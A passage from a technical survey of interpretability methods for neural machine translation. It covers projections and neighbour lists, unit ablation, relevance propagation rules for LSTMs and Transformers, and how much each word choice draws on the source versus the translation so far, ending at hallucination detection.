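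The order of the neighbours is the same in both datasets, so a t-SNE map is better evidence of which states are close than of how distinct the groups are. Even the evidence of closeness is imperfect, because a two-dimensional map can't preserve every state's neighbours.

The best-known projection in translation comes from *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes a single recurrent model for several languages. The researchers took 74 sentences available in English, Japanese and Korean, and had a model translate each version into the other two languages. This gave 444 translations and 9,978 decoding steps. At each step they recorded the context vector, the output of cross-attention, and then used t-SNE to map these vectors in three dimensions.

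The points mostly grouped by meaning. One cluster contained the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, from all three source languages. The researchers took this as evidence for an interlingua, a shared representation of meaning that doesn't depend on the language. The map supports the claim that sentences with the same meaning have similar vectors, whatever their language. It can't show how similar the vectors are, or whether the model also separates the languages in some dimensions that have little effect on the distances.

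A second map showed less sharing. It came from a model trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, which then translated Portuguese directly into Spanish without having seen any examples. Many of these direct translations formed a large region of their own. To test whether this separation was related to translation quality, the researchers measured distances between the original 1,024-dimensional vectors instead of on the map. The further a direct translation's vectors were from those of the same sentence in a trained direction, the lower its BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42. This correlation is moderate, but it is stronger evidence than the map because t-SNE's distortions don't affect it.

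### Lists of nearest neighbours

An analyst can also list the states closest to a given state in the full space instead of plotting them. This requires a stored collection of states from other sentences and a measure of closeness, often cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The list avoids the distortions of projection, but even the nearest states may be far away, so it can make states seem similar when they hardly are.

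*An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Ghader and Monz, 2019) uses such lists to compare a recurrent model with a Transformer. Ghader and Monz trained both to translate between English and German, ran them on 100,000 sentences left out of training, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each encoder state in the top layer. A word has a different state each time it occurs, so two occurrences of *deregulation*, for example, can have different neighbours. The word's embedding is the same every time, so it has only one list.

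They used three measures. The first is the share of a state's neighbours that are also among the ten nearest neighbours of the word's embedding. The second is the share that WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists as synonyms, opposites, or broader or narrower terms of the word. For German they used its counterpart, GermaNet. For the third, which compares grammar, they parsed the sentences, took the smallest phrase around each word, and scored how well its structure matched the phrases around the neighbours.

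| Measure | English source, recurrent | English source, Transformer | German source, recurrent | German source, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours shared with the embedding | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Neighbours related in WordNet or GermaNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Match of phrase structure (precision) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

In both models, most of a state's neighbours differ from those of the word's embedding, so the encoder has changed the representation a great deal. The word labels on an attention heatmap therefore describe the states only loosely, especially in the recurrent model.

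Ghader and Monz conclude that the Transformer captures more of a word's meaning and the recurrent model more of its grammar. The evidence on meaning is strong in both languages, but the difference in grammar almost disappears for German. They also describe the 18% and 24% as the share of the information in the states that the embeddings already contain. That claim is too strong, because two vectors can have different neighbours and still hold much of the same information.

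They attribute the gap between the models to recurrence, which makes the path from an embedding to its state more complicated. Consistent with this explanation, the overlap with the embedding's neighbours falls from about the fifth word onwards in the recurrent model but doesn't in the Transformer. However, some of the gap may come from residual connections, which their Transformer had and their recurrent model lacked.

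In the recurrent encoder, the states of the right-to-left network shared 24% of their neighbours with the embedding, compared with 12% for the left-to-right network. The left-to-right network's share fell towards the end of the sentence, perhaps because later states have to represent more context.

### Debugging a translation with Seq2Seq-Vis

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) combines neighbour lists and projections in an interactive tool for developers. The tool stores the hidden states of 50,000 training sentences. When the model translates a new sentence, the tool finds the stored states closest to each new one and shows the sentences they came from. It also plots the new sentence's states as a path in a projection, and shows the attention weights, the most probable next words, and the partial translations that beam search considered.

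In the main example, a German-to-English model has to translate *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird* ("The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets"). It writes "when it gets to the streets" and leaves out *dark*. The analyst goes through the possible causes in order:

1. The encoder may have misread *dunkel* ("dark"). But most of the 20 nearest neighbours of its state come from similar uses of *dunkel*, so this seems unlikely.
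2. The decoder may not have been ready to write *dark*. The analyst looks up the neighbours of the decoder state at *gets* and checks which words came next in those training sentences. They include *dark*, *darker* and *darkness*.
3. Attention may have been on the wrong word. After *gets*, however, *dunkel* has a very heavy weight.
4. The model may have given *dark* too low a probability. It did rank *to* above *dark*, but only just.
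5. Beam search may have dropped the right translation. The tree of partial translations shows that the search never followed up *dark*.

The analyst then clicks on *dark* to force the model to use it, and the model completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the beam was probably too narrow.

The last step is the most informative because the analyst changes something and observes the result. It shows that the model could produce the right translation once *dark* was in the target prefix, but finding out whether a wider beam would have found *dark* requires a separate test. The neighbour lists helped to rule out causes, but the analyst located the error using the probabilities and the search tree. The analyst can also replace a source word, rewrite part of the translation or move the attention weights, and compare the new output with the old.

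Neighbour lists can reveal information that isn't in the output yet. In another sentence, the model had to write *he* and then *spoke*, although the German verb *gesprochen* comes much later in the source. The training examples closest to the decoder state at *he* were often followed by a form of *speak*, so the state seems to have already contained information about the verb. When a poorly trained model repeated itself, writing *in Stuttgart in Stuttgart*, the path on the map showed that its states kept returning to almost the same place.

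The designers tried adding line charts of the hidden states themselves, but the experts they consulted rejected these as too noisy.

### Information that the decoder may not use

All three displays can show that a state contains some information, but the model may not use that information to choose a word.

An entry in a hidden state can track a feature of the sentence without affecting the scores of the words being compared. Suppose the final hidden state has two entries, (2, 5), and the vectors stored for *votre* and *ton* are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The scores are the dot products, 2 and 1. If the second entry tracked the tense of the verb perfectly, a heatmap of it would show a clear pattern, but changing the entry from 5 to −5 would not change either score.

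Something similar seems to happen in real models. Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, who trained a classifier to read the tense of a sentence from a translation model's encoder states. The classifier was correct about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the model's translations had the correct tense. The researchers concluded that the decoder loses part of the information. In another study that Belinkov and Glass cite, models whose states did better on such classification tests tended to translate worse. Belinkov and Glass argue that most of this research measures correlation, and the field also needs to measure how the information in a state affects the output.

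### Changing a unit and translating again

To test this directly, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set some units to zero at every source word, and then let the decoder translate. In an English-to-Spanish model, erasing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by only 2 to 3. So the decoder depends on the units that different models have in common.

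They also ranked directions in the state, each of which combines many units. Erasing the top five lowered the score by 15 points. Much of the important information is therefore spread over many units, and a heatmap of any single unit would not show it.

Erasing a unit can show that it matters but not what it does. To learn what units do, Bau and colleagues tried to change one grammatical property of a translation by changing a unit's value. They found the units that best predicted the tense of the translated verb, changed the value of the best predictor at a source verb, and checked whether the verb in the new translation had the other tense.

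| Change | Units changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Modifying one unit out of 500 changed the tense of two-thirds of past-tense verbs and lowered BLEU by about 2 points. For "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the French verb went from *a appuyé* ("supported") to *appuie* ("supports"). This answers the objection for tense, because it shows that the decoder responds to the unit. The evidence for gender is much weaker. Bau and colleagues suspect that gender and number are spread over more units, although changing more than five didn't help.

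The size of the changes also limits what the experiment proves. The values in an LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1. Setting the unit to 0 was enough to get the present tense in Spanish, and −1 was enough in Russian, but the French example needed −20 and the Chinese one −50. No sentence could produce such values, so these two examples show that the unit can force a change of tense but leave open whether it normally determines tense. Too large a change can also ruin the translation. When the researchers changed a unit associated with grammatical number to make "The interested parties" singular in Spanish, moderate values gave the correct *La parte interesada*, but higher ones gave *Gran útil* ("great useful").

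### Units close to the output

For units in the last layer, an analyst can calculate the effect on each word from the model's weights. Ruiz Wilson (2024), in *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, did this for the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. The last feed-forward network in its decoder has 4,096 units. Each unit adds a fixed vector w_i to the decoder's state, multiplied by the unit's activation g_i. With u_t as the stored vector for word t, the unit's direct contribution to that word's score is

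g_i × (w_i · u_t)

Nothing stands between these units and the scores that could ignore them. The contribution also differs from word to word, so a unit can favour *votre* over *ton*. (Researchers have extended this way of reading a state to the earlier layers of language models.)

Ruiz Wilson listed the words and word pieces whose scores each unit raises or lowers most, and looked up which of 108 languages they belong to. The unit with the clearest pattern raised the scores of words from Bantu languages, a family spoken across much of Africa. Another lowered the scores of words from Serbian and Bosnian, which the model treats as separate languages although linguists often consider them varieties of one. A third unit's words came from many languages, but the entries it lowered most were nearly all punctuation marks.

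These labels depend on how the analyst counts. By the first measure, the Serbian and Bosnian unit appeared to concern English and Bosnian, and this odd pairing disappeared only when Ruiz Wilson gave less weight to word pieces that many languages share. The study also examined only the weights, which show what a unit would do if it were active. A unit with large weights has no effect on a translation if its activation is zero. Ruiz Wilson did not change any units to see whether the output language changed, whereas the experiments of Bau and colleagues show what happens when someone activates a unit.

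### Which displays do translators find useful?

Most of these tools are for developers. NMTVis, from the 2018 thesis *A visual analytics approach for explainability of deep neural networks*, was an early exception. It lets translators correct a translation while looking at the attention weights and the alternatives from beam search. In an online study, most participants rated it positively and preferred it to a traditional text-based system, especially for large documents.

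Gonzalez-Saez, Nakhlé and colleagues (2024) compared several displays in *Exploring NMT Explainability for Translators Using NMT Visualising Tools*. Six translators working from English into Chinese, French or Spanish tried them on the same ten sentences and discussed them as a group. Three of the six, one per language, then rated each display. The ratings are only indicative because so few people took part. They also don't cover hidden states, because the translators didn't test the projections that the paper lists among the available displays.

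The translators found the most probable next words and the beam search tree most useful. Both show alternatives they can use. For *requested*, the French model's candidates also included *exiger*, *prier*, *réclamer*, *vouloir* and *solliciter*. The translators still wanted probabilities for whole words, because the model splits a word like *solicité* into three pieces and gives each its own probability.

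Attention came last for ease of understanding and for showing the model's uncertainty, although the project's machine translation experts rated it the most accurate display. The translators thought it could still be useful for teaching. Heatmaps based on gradients did only slightly better. In one case, the Chinese model had translated a mother's repeated "calls" with a word that means "appeal", but the heatmap connected the right words, so the translators were unsure whether they could trust the heatmap.

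## Which words contributed to a hidden state?

A plot can suggest that a hidden state contains the tense of a verb, but it doesn't show which words that information came from. Relevance propagation can trace the information back, starting from any unit in the network. It divides the unit's value among the units that fed into it, then divides each share the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the words.

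Sebastian Bach and others devised the method in 2015 to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Yanzhuo Ding, Liu and colleagues adapted it to the recurrent model of Bahdanau and colleagues. They wanted to know how much each word contributes to the encoder states, the source context (the weighted average that cross-attention produces), the decoder state, and the vector for the output word. (Yanzhuo Ding is not the Shuoyang Ding who led the study of gradients and word alignment.)

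### Dividing a unit among its inputs

Most units are weighted sums of other units. If unit u enters the sum for unit v with weight W_{u,v}, its weight ratio is its share of that sum:

w_{u→v} = W_{u,v} u / Σ_{u′} W_{u′,v} u′

If v = 2a − b, with a = 3 and b = 2, the two terms are 6 and −2, so v is 4. The weight ratios are 1.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by v gives a relevance of 6 for a and −2 for b. The relevances add up to 4, and the minus sign means b made v smaller.

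A unit further back may feed several later units z, and it collects a share of the relevance of each:

r_{u←v} = Σ_z w_{u→z} r_{z←v}

This recursion starts at v, whose relevance to itself is its own value. If a was the sum of two units with values 1 and 2, those units receive 2 and 4 of its relevance of 6. The ratios going into any unit add up to one, so the total relevance stays at 4 however far back the analyst goes. Researchers call this property conservation.

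The network also contains operations that aren't weighted sums. For example, a recurrent model multiplies values by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each value passes through. Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues give each operation its own rule.

| Operation | How relevance is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | In proportion to each weighted term | 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 gives 6 and −2 |
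| Elementwise product | In proportion to the factors, as if the network had added them | 2 × 3 = 6 gives 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Maximum | Everything to the largest input | max(2, 3) = 3 gives 0 and 3 |

They ignore activation functions such as the sigmoid, so a unit's relevance passes unchanged from the function's output to its input.

The method scores each word by adding up the relevance of every entry of its embedding to every unit of the hidden state. Positive and negative relevances can cancel in this sum. If one word alone sets one unit to 4 and another unit to −4, its relevances are 4 and −4, so its score is zero even though it determined both units. The score measures what the word contributed to the sum of the state's units, which has no special role in the model.

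### When the terms nearly cancel

If b is 5.9 instead, then v = 6 − 5.9 = 0.1, and dividing 6 and −5.9 by v gives weight ratios of 60 and −59. These large ratios do no harm if the analyst is explaining v itself, because multiplying them by 0.1 gives 6 and −5.9 again. They become a problem when the relevance that reaches v from later layers is much larger than v.

Suppose v controls a gate through a sigmoid. The gate's value is then 0.525, and because the method ignores the sigmoid, it passes a relevance of 0.525 back to v. The unit a receives 60 × 0.525 = 31.5 and b receives −31.0. If b rises slightly to 6.1, v becomes −0.1 and the gate falls only slightly, to 0.475. But a now receives −28.5 and b receives 29.0, so both relevances have changed sign. They add up to the gate's value in both cases, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

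The rule for elementwise products can fail in the same way. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of −0.49, the product is −0.245. The rule divides by the sum of the factors, which is only 0.01, so the gate receives −12.25 and the value about 12.0.

A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the ratios of 60 and −59 shrink to 30 and −29.5. They add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half the relevance disappears. A larger constant makes the scores more stable but leaves more of the unit's value unexplained. The formulas in the 2017 study include no such constant.

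### What relevance showed about translation errors

Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English model on 1.25 million sentence pairs and applied the method to its translations of a standard test set. The model scored 32.73 BLEU on the separate set they used to select it.

The results for the encoder states were as one would expect. For *nian* ("years") in a phrase meaning "in the last two years", the neighbouring *liang* ("two") contributed more to the left-to-right state than the word before *liang* did. In the right-to-left state, more distant words were generally less relevant.

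When the model wrote *visit* after *my*, attention identified the right source word, *canbai*. Relevance at the source context was also mostly on *canbai*, with some on the next word, *shi* ("is"). At the output word, *canbai* and the English *my* were both important, though cross-attention weights can't show the contribution of *my*. The decoder state between them was much less informative because most words had high relevance there, a pattern the researchers frequently saw in other sentences. Their account of the model's errors therefore relies mainly on the source context and the output word.

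In one error, the source sentence reports that Pakistan's president won votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but the translation omits the house and ends at "in the senate". When the model produced the end-of-sentence token, attention correctly pointed to *zhong* ("house"), the word still to be translated. Relevance at the source context was higher for the Chinese end-of-sentence token. At the output word, an end-of-sentence token and the English *senate* had the highest relevance. Attention and relevance can disagree about the source context because attention attributes the whole encoder vector at *zhong* to that word, whereas relevance propagation traces the vector back to all the words that contributed to it.

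In another sentence, the model produced "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". At the second *history*, the most relevant words for the output were *meiguoren* ("Americans"), *lishi* ("history") and the English *the* just before it. The researchers conclude that wrong attention and the target prefix both contributed to the repetition. But *the* would help to predict almost any noun, and *meiguoren* should have favoured *americans*. The map shows which words contributed to the vector, but not why the model chose *history* over *americans*.

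The third case is a word unrelated to the source. The model translated a sentence about a meeting whose key topic was transatlantic relations as "a key topic of the meeting is to forge ahead". At *forge*, attention was on *kuadaxiyang* ("transatlantic"), while relevance at the output word was spread over several source and target words. Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues say that unrelated words are more likely when many words have high relevance. This would be a useful warning sign, but they don't report how often it also happens with correct words. They found a similar pattern when the model added the word *democratic*. Attention was on the Chinese for "confidence", but relevance at the output word was higher for the end-of-sentence token and the target prefix.

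The last error reverses the meaning. The source sentence means that there can be no talk of development without solving the problem of subsistence, but the model wrote "we will talk about development". When the model produced *about*, attention and relevance both ranked the negation *bu* ("not") highest. The researchers suggest that *will talk* in the target prefix had the most influence, but this conflicts with their scores. Relevance to a vector doesn't show whether a word made *about* more or less likely, so *bu* could have had a large effect on the vector without producing a negation.

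### Why relevance changes from layer to layer

The study reports that a word's relevance can vary greatly between layers, but much of this variation follows from how the model is built. Suppose one source word accounts for 90% of a unit in the source context, and the source context accounts for a third of a unit in the decoder state. The other two thirds come from the previous decoder state and the previous target word. If the source word has no other route to the decoder unit, its share there is 30%. The previous state already combines many words from earlier steps, which probably explains why relevance at the decoder state is so spread out.

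The output network also receives the source context and the previous target word directly, so both can affect the output without passing through the new state. This may be why the relevance for *visit* was concentrated again on *canbai* and *my* after being spread over most words one step earlier.

Unlike attention weights, relevances add up to the value of the unit the analyst is explaining, so their scale changes from unit to unit. A relevance of 2 is half of the total for a unit with the value 4 and a tenth for a unit with the value 20. A word whose score falls from one layer to the next therefore hasn't necessarily become less important.

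The study also counts only source words as contributors to the source context, although the target prefix helped set the attention weights. Its scores therefore describe what the source context was made of, given those weights, but not why the model attended where it did.

### Testing the rule for products

The 2017 study explains a few chosen sentences and has no quantitative test. Its explanations of the errors are plausible, but the researchers never removed *senate* or *will talk* to see whether the translation improved. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the method had been "validated only visually" and tested its product rule on a task with a known answer.

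The researchers trained 50 small LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to read a list of numbers and add up two of them. A good explanation should give all the relevance to those two numbers, and the relevance should rise and fall with their values. With the 2017 rule, the two numbers received only 18% of the relevance, and the correlation between relevance and value was 0.01 for the first number and 0.10 for the second. The researchers also tested a rule that assigns all the relevance to the value a gate multiplies and none to the gate itself. With that rule, the two numbers received 99.95% of the relevance, and the correlations were above 0.999.

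They also deleted up to three words from film reviews, starting with the most relevant. They put the resulting loss of accuracy on a scale where 0 is the loss from deleting random words and 100 is the loss from deleting words chosen by a deletion test. The 2017 rule scored 15, gradient times embedding scored 66, and the rule that ignores gates scored 97.

These networks weren't translation models, but the translation model also has gates at every step, so there is little reason to expect the rule to work better there. The rule treats a product as if it were a sum. In 2 × 3, setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6, but the rule gives the factors only 2.4 and 3.6. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give an argument for ignoring the gate. A gate is always above zero, so the nearest input at which the product is zero has the same gate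 and a value of zero, and the whole difference between the two inputs is due to the value. They also found that the 2017 rule needed a stabilising constant of 0.2, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules they tried.

### What changes in a Transformer

Shuoyang Ding and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had "concerns with the mathematical soundness" of relevance propagation for attention models. They gave no argument, but later work shows a reason for concern. The attention weights and the value vectors they multiply both depend on the words, and the 2017 study gives no specific rule for the softmax. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, an early use of the method on a translation Transformer, measured the relevance of whole attention heads. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, note that neither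 this paper nor the 2017 study describes any extension of the original rules.

Voita and colleagues use a linear function to approximate each softmax, residual connection and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector to a standard spread). Each input's term is its gradient times its value, plus an equal share of the function's value when all inputs are zero. They then count only positive terms, so the terms can't cancel and the ratios can't grow without limit. In the example above, a would receive everything and b nothing, whether b is 2 or 5.9. They start from the score of the most probable next word instead of a hidden state, which lets them calculate the proportions of that score that come from the source and from the target prefix.

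As a result, the method can no longer show when one word makes another less likely, as the German *nur* did with *should*. Voita and colleagues chose this version because heatmaps that included negative terms did not look reasonable, so their choice was based on plausibility rather than faithfulness.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows where conservation fails when an analyst multiplies gradients by inputs. It fails in the attention head, because the weights change with the words they multiply, and much more severely in layer normalisation. Making a vector 1% longer hardly changes its normalised value. Gradient times input measures the effect of such a change, so the scores add up to almost zero. The share conserved is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is the small constant in the normalisation. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is about 0.001%. This may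 partly explain why gradient times embedding gave such poor word links in the Transformer without smoothing.

Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the explanation. Both steps then become weighted sums, and the ordinary ratio applies. In practice, the analyst blocks the gradient through these two quantities and computes gradient times input. This also avoids the small denominators. If v is 0.1 and the output changes by g for each unit of change in v, the relevance of v is 0.1 × g. Multiplying this by the ratio of 60 gives 6 × g as the relevance of a, because the division by 0.1 cancels out.

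If attention weights are treated as constants, a word gets no credit for directing attention. For example, if a word in the target prefix made the decoder attend to *Hunger* instead of *habe*, only the contents of the attended vectors would receive relevance from that step. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance through the attention weights too. Their rule gives half to the weight and half to the value vector, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. They report that this method gave more faithful explanations than others on several models, including Llama 2 and Flan-T5.

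Splitting each product equally makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The order changes neither the function nor the result of deleting any number. The 2017 rule has the same flaw, since it gives the first number 5.8 in one order and 3.4 in the other. The shares add up to 24 in every case, so conservation can't determine which division is right.

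You and colleagues then checked both approaches on BERT against the effect of hiding one word at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with relevance sent through them. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they instead removed many words in order of relevance, sending relevance through the weights did slightly better on the short reviews. They tested only BERT and small artificial models, and they warn that hiding words may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

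Later rules have largely dealt with exploding ratios and lost relevance, but not with how much credit attention weights should get. *Playing the network backward*, from May 2026, still lists both approaches. According to *Revisiting LRP*, the existing rules for Transformers also ignore the vectors that mark each word's position, which again breaks conservation.

Which rule works best also seems to depend on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used both rules to explain language models' choices between singular and plural verbs, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens. For a small Llama 3 model, it was in 88% of cases when relevance was sent through the attention weights and in 69% when the weights were treated as constant. For the small version of GPT-2, the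 figures were 71% and 74%. The two models are built from similar components, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

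## How much of a word's choice comes from the source, and how much from the translation so far?

Once a translation has reached *ladies and*, those words make *gentlemen* almost certain to come next. A map that scores only the words of the German source cannot show this influence. It ranks those words against one another, so one of them ranks highest even if the whole source had little effect on the choice. To find out how much the source mattered, an analyst needs scores for the source and the target prefix (the translation so far) on a common scale.

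Attention weights do not show how much the source and the translation so far each contribute to a word's choice, because the weights over each one sum to one separately. Gradients cover both inputs, but their total varies from word to word. The noise test that Ferrando and Costa-jussà ran in 2021 gives a figure for each side, but those figures exaggerate differences. Relevance propagation starts with a fixed total and divides it among all the words in both inputs.

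### Dividing a prediction into two shares

Voita and colleagues start from the score of the word that the model considers most probable and send it back through the decoder. At every decoder layer, some of the relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder, and from there to the source words. The rest ends up on the words of the target prefix. The amounts that reach the two sides add up to the original score. Suppose *gentlemen* has a score of 8, of which 2 reaches the German words and 6 reaches the English ones. The source share is then 25% and the prefix share 75%. For the word at position t,

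R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The first word of a translation always has a source share of 100%, because there is no prefix yet.

The percentages depend on how the method treats negative terms. Suppose the source words add 5 and −4 to a unit and the prefix adds 2. The source then supplies 1 of the total of 3, or 33%. Voita and colleagues count only the positive terms, which gives the source 5 out of 7, or 71%. A single share therefore means little by itself. *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, an online version of a talk about this research, emphasizes how the shares change rather than their size.

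### How the shares change along the sentence

Voita and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers to translate English into French, using between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. To compare positions fairly, they averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens.

The source share falls as the translation gets longer. One proposed explanation is that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with. Part of the fall may simply come from having more earlier words to draw on, since the second word has one and the twentieth has nineteen. The share drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token, so the model seems to predict the end of the sentence mostly from the words it has already generated. *Shared Semantics,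 Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar trend in language models outside translation, where a steadily growing share of the attribution goes to the generated text.

The model's reliance on the source also depends on the prefix. When the model continued its own translations, it relied on the source more, and on fewer source words, than when it continued a human reference. Voita and colleagues think this is because a model's own translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering. An analyst who uses forced decoding on reference translations will therefore tend to underestimate how much the model uses the source when it translates normally.

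They then supplied prefixes from unrelated sentences. The source share fell sharply at every position, even when the random prefix was only one token long. They interpret this as hallucination, in which the model continues the text fluently and ignores the source. The result shows that the model doesn't just discard an unrelated prefix. But the researchers supplied the prefixes themselves, so the result doesn't establish that hallucinations in ordinary use also have low source shares.

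One possible cause of this dependence is the way models learn. In ordinary training the prefix is always correct, whereas in use it contains the model's own mistakes, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Voita and colleagues compared the ordinary model with two that had met imperfect prefixes:

- Minimum risk training samples 50 complete translations of each sentence from the model and rewards the better ones. With random prefixes, this model had the highest source share of all.
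- Word dropout on the target side replaces 10% of the prefix words with random ones during training. This also raised the source share.

Replacing source words during training lowered the source's share of the influence on each word choice when the translation so far was random. The model apparently learns to rely less on whichever input was unreliable in training.

### More data and longer training

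Models trained on more sentence pairs generally had a higher source share, concentrated on fewer source words. Findings from small research models may therefore not apply to commercial systems.

In the model trained on 1 million sentence pairs, the source share first fell during training, then rose, then changed only slowly. After about 20,000 of roughly 57,000 training batches, the model already relied on nearly the same words as at the end. Training on 20 million pairs had a further slow stage in which the contributions became more concentrated.

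*Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* compares these stages with the model's translations. When a partly trained English-to-German model translated "six months of construction works, that's brutal", it first produced the most frequent German token, then frequent pairs and longer phrases, all unrelated to the source. Words related to the English sentence appeared later. So in the first stage, while the source share is falling, the model learns what German usually looks like. The share then rises quickly as translation quality improves, and the late changes are mostly in word order. The translations are good evidence for the shares because they show independently that the model was not using the source when its share was low.

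### ALTI+: following the shares forwards

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues proposed ALTI+, a different way to calculate the shares. It measures how much each vector contributes to the output of each attention block, rather than sending a score backwards, and multiplies these contributions along every path from the input words to the last layer.

1. **Split the output of an attention block into vectors.** The block adds up one vector per position and the residual, then normalises the sum. If the normalising factor stays fixed, the normalised output y is also a sum of transformed vectors T_j, apart from constant terms.
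2. **Compare each vector with the output.** The size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the same measure gives the distance between two vectors. The contribution of T_j is max(0, size of y − distance from y to T_j), divided by the total for all the vectors.
3. **Join the decoder's two attention blocks.** Cross-attention gives a share to each encoder vector and one to the residual, which came from self-attention over the prefix. If the residual has 60% and self-attention divided its output equally between *ladies* and *and*, each of them gets 30%.
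4. **Trace the encoder vectors back to source words.** Multiplying the tables of contributions for all the encoder layers shows how much each source word supplied to each encoder vector.
5. **Chain the decoder layers.** From the second decoder layer on, the vectors at the prefix positions already contain information from the source. The source therefore gets what the current layer adds directly, plus its share of what those vectors already held.

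The second step gives different results from measuring lengths. Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0). The output has a size of 4. The first vector is at a distance of 1 from the output, so it scores 4 − 1 = 3. The second is at a distance of 5, and 4 − 5 is negative, so it scores 0. By length alone, the second vector would have received about a fifth of the credit, although it pulled the output the other way. Like the positive-only rule of Voita and colleagues, this step hides such opposition.

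The final shares depend mostly on how contributions accumulate across layers. If every decoder layer takes 30% of its output from the encoder and 70% from the prefix positions, the source share is 30% after one layer, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% after two, and 88% after six. A cross-attention map of the last layer would leave out most of the source share, because most of it enters through earlier layers.

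Applying the method to the encoder gives an idea of how far a label on a heatmap can be trusted. In a German-to-English model, 41% of the final encoder vector at a position came from the word at that position. In a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the figure was above 47%.

For word alignment, the cross-attention contributions had a lower AER than vector lengths, even when the lengths included the residual and the normalisation (38.8% against 42.5%). The improvement therefore seems to come from comparing each vector with the output. But this test covers only the first two steps in one layer, and AER doesn't measure the prefix's influence, so the test can't confirm the division between source and prefix.

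The two methods also seem to disagree about the source's end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues found that it contributed more to the translation than any other source token, while Ferrando and colleagues found that it contributed almost nothing in cross-attention. The models and the quantities differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. The difference may arise because Voita and colleagues also pass relevance through the attention weights, which gives a token credit for drawing attention away from the others. Analysts shouldn't compare percentages from one method with those from the other.

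ALTI+ stops at the last decoder state and leaves out the step that scores the vocabulary, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Its shares for the source and the translation so far are therefore the same for *votre* and *ton*, as attention weights are.

### Translating into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to the 100-language model M2M. In one Spanish-to-English example, *for* depended on the earlier *thanks*, and *Williams* depended on *Mr.* The influence of the tag that sets the output language was nearly constant, dropping only for names and for words that many languages share, such as *hobby*.

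The source shares followed similar patterns in translation between English and French or Spanish. For Zulu and Xhosa, which had fewer than a million training examples each, the source share was much lower when the model translated from English than when it translated into English. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a Zulu prefix affects the model somewhat like a corrupted prefix does, making the model more likely to stop relying on the source.

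Later annotations are consistent with this. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had professional translators mark hallucinations in the output of the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200. In language pairs with little training data, such as English and Yoruba, translations from English contained more hallucinations than translations into English. The low source shares may also have a more harmless cause. Zulu packs a lot of grammar into long words, which models tend to split into many pieces, and the later pieces of a word depend heavily on the earlier ones.

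### Does a low source share reveal a hallucination?

If a hallucination is a translation detached from its source, a low source share should reveal it. Ferrando and colleagues found that the source share dropped when they induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. But corrupting the prefix may itself change the balance between source and prefix, so a fair test needs naturally occurring hallucinations.

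In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested methods for detecting hallucinations on the 3,415 German-to-English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had used. Annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. For each translation, they averaged the ALTI+ source share of its tokens. They compared this with the model's average log-probability for its own words and with four external tools: COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality; LASER and LaBSE, which compare the meanings of two sentences across languages; and XNLI, a classifier that checks whether each sentence implies the other.

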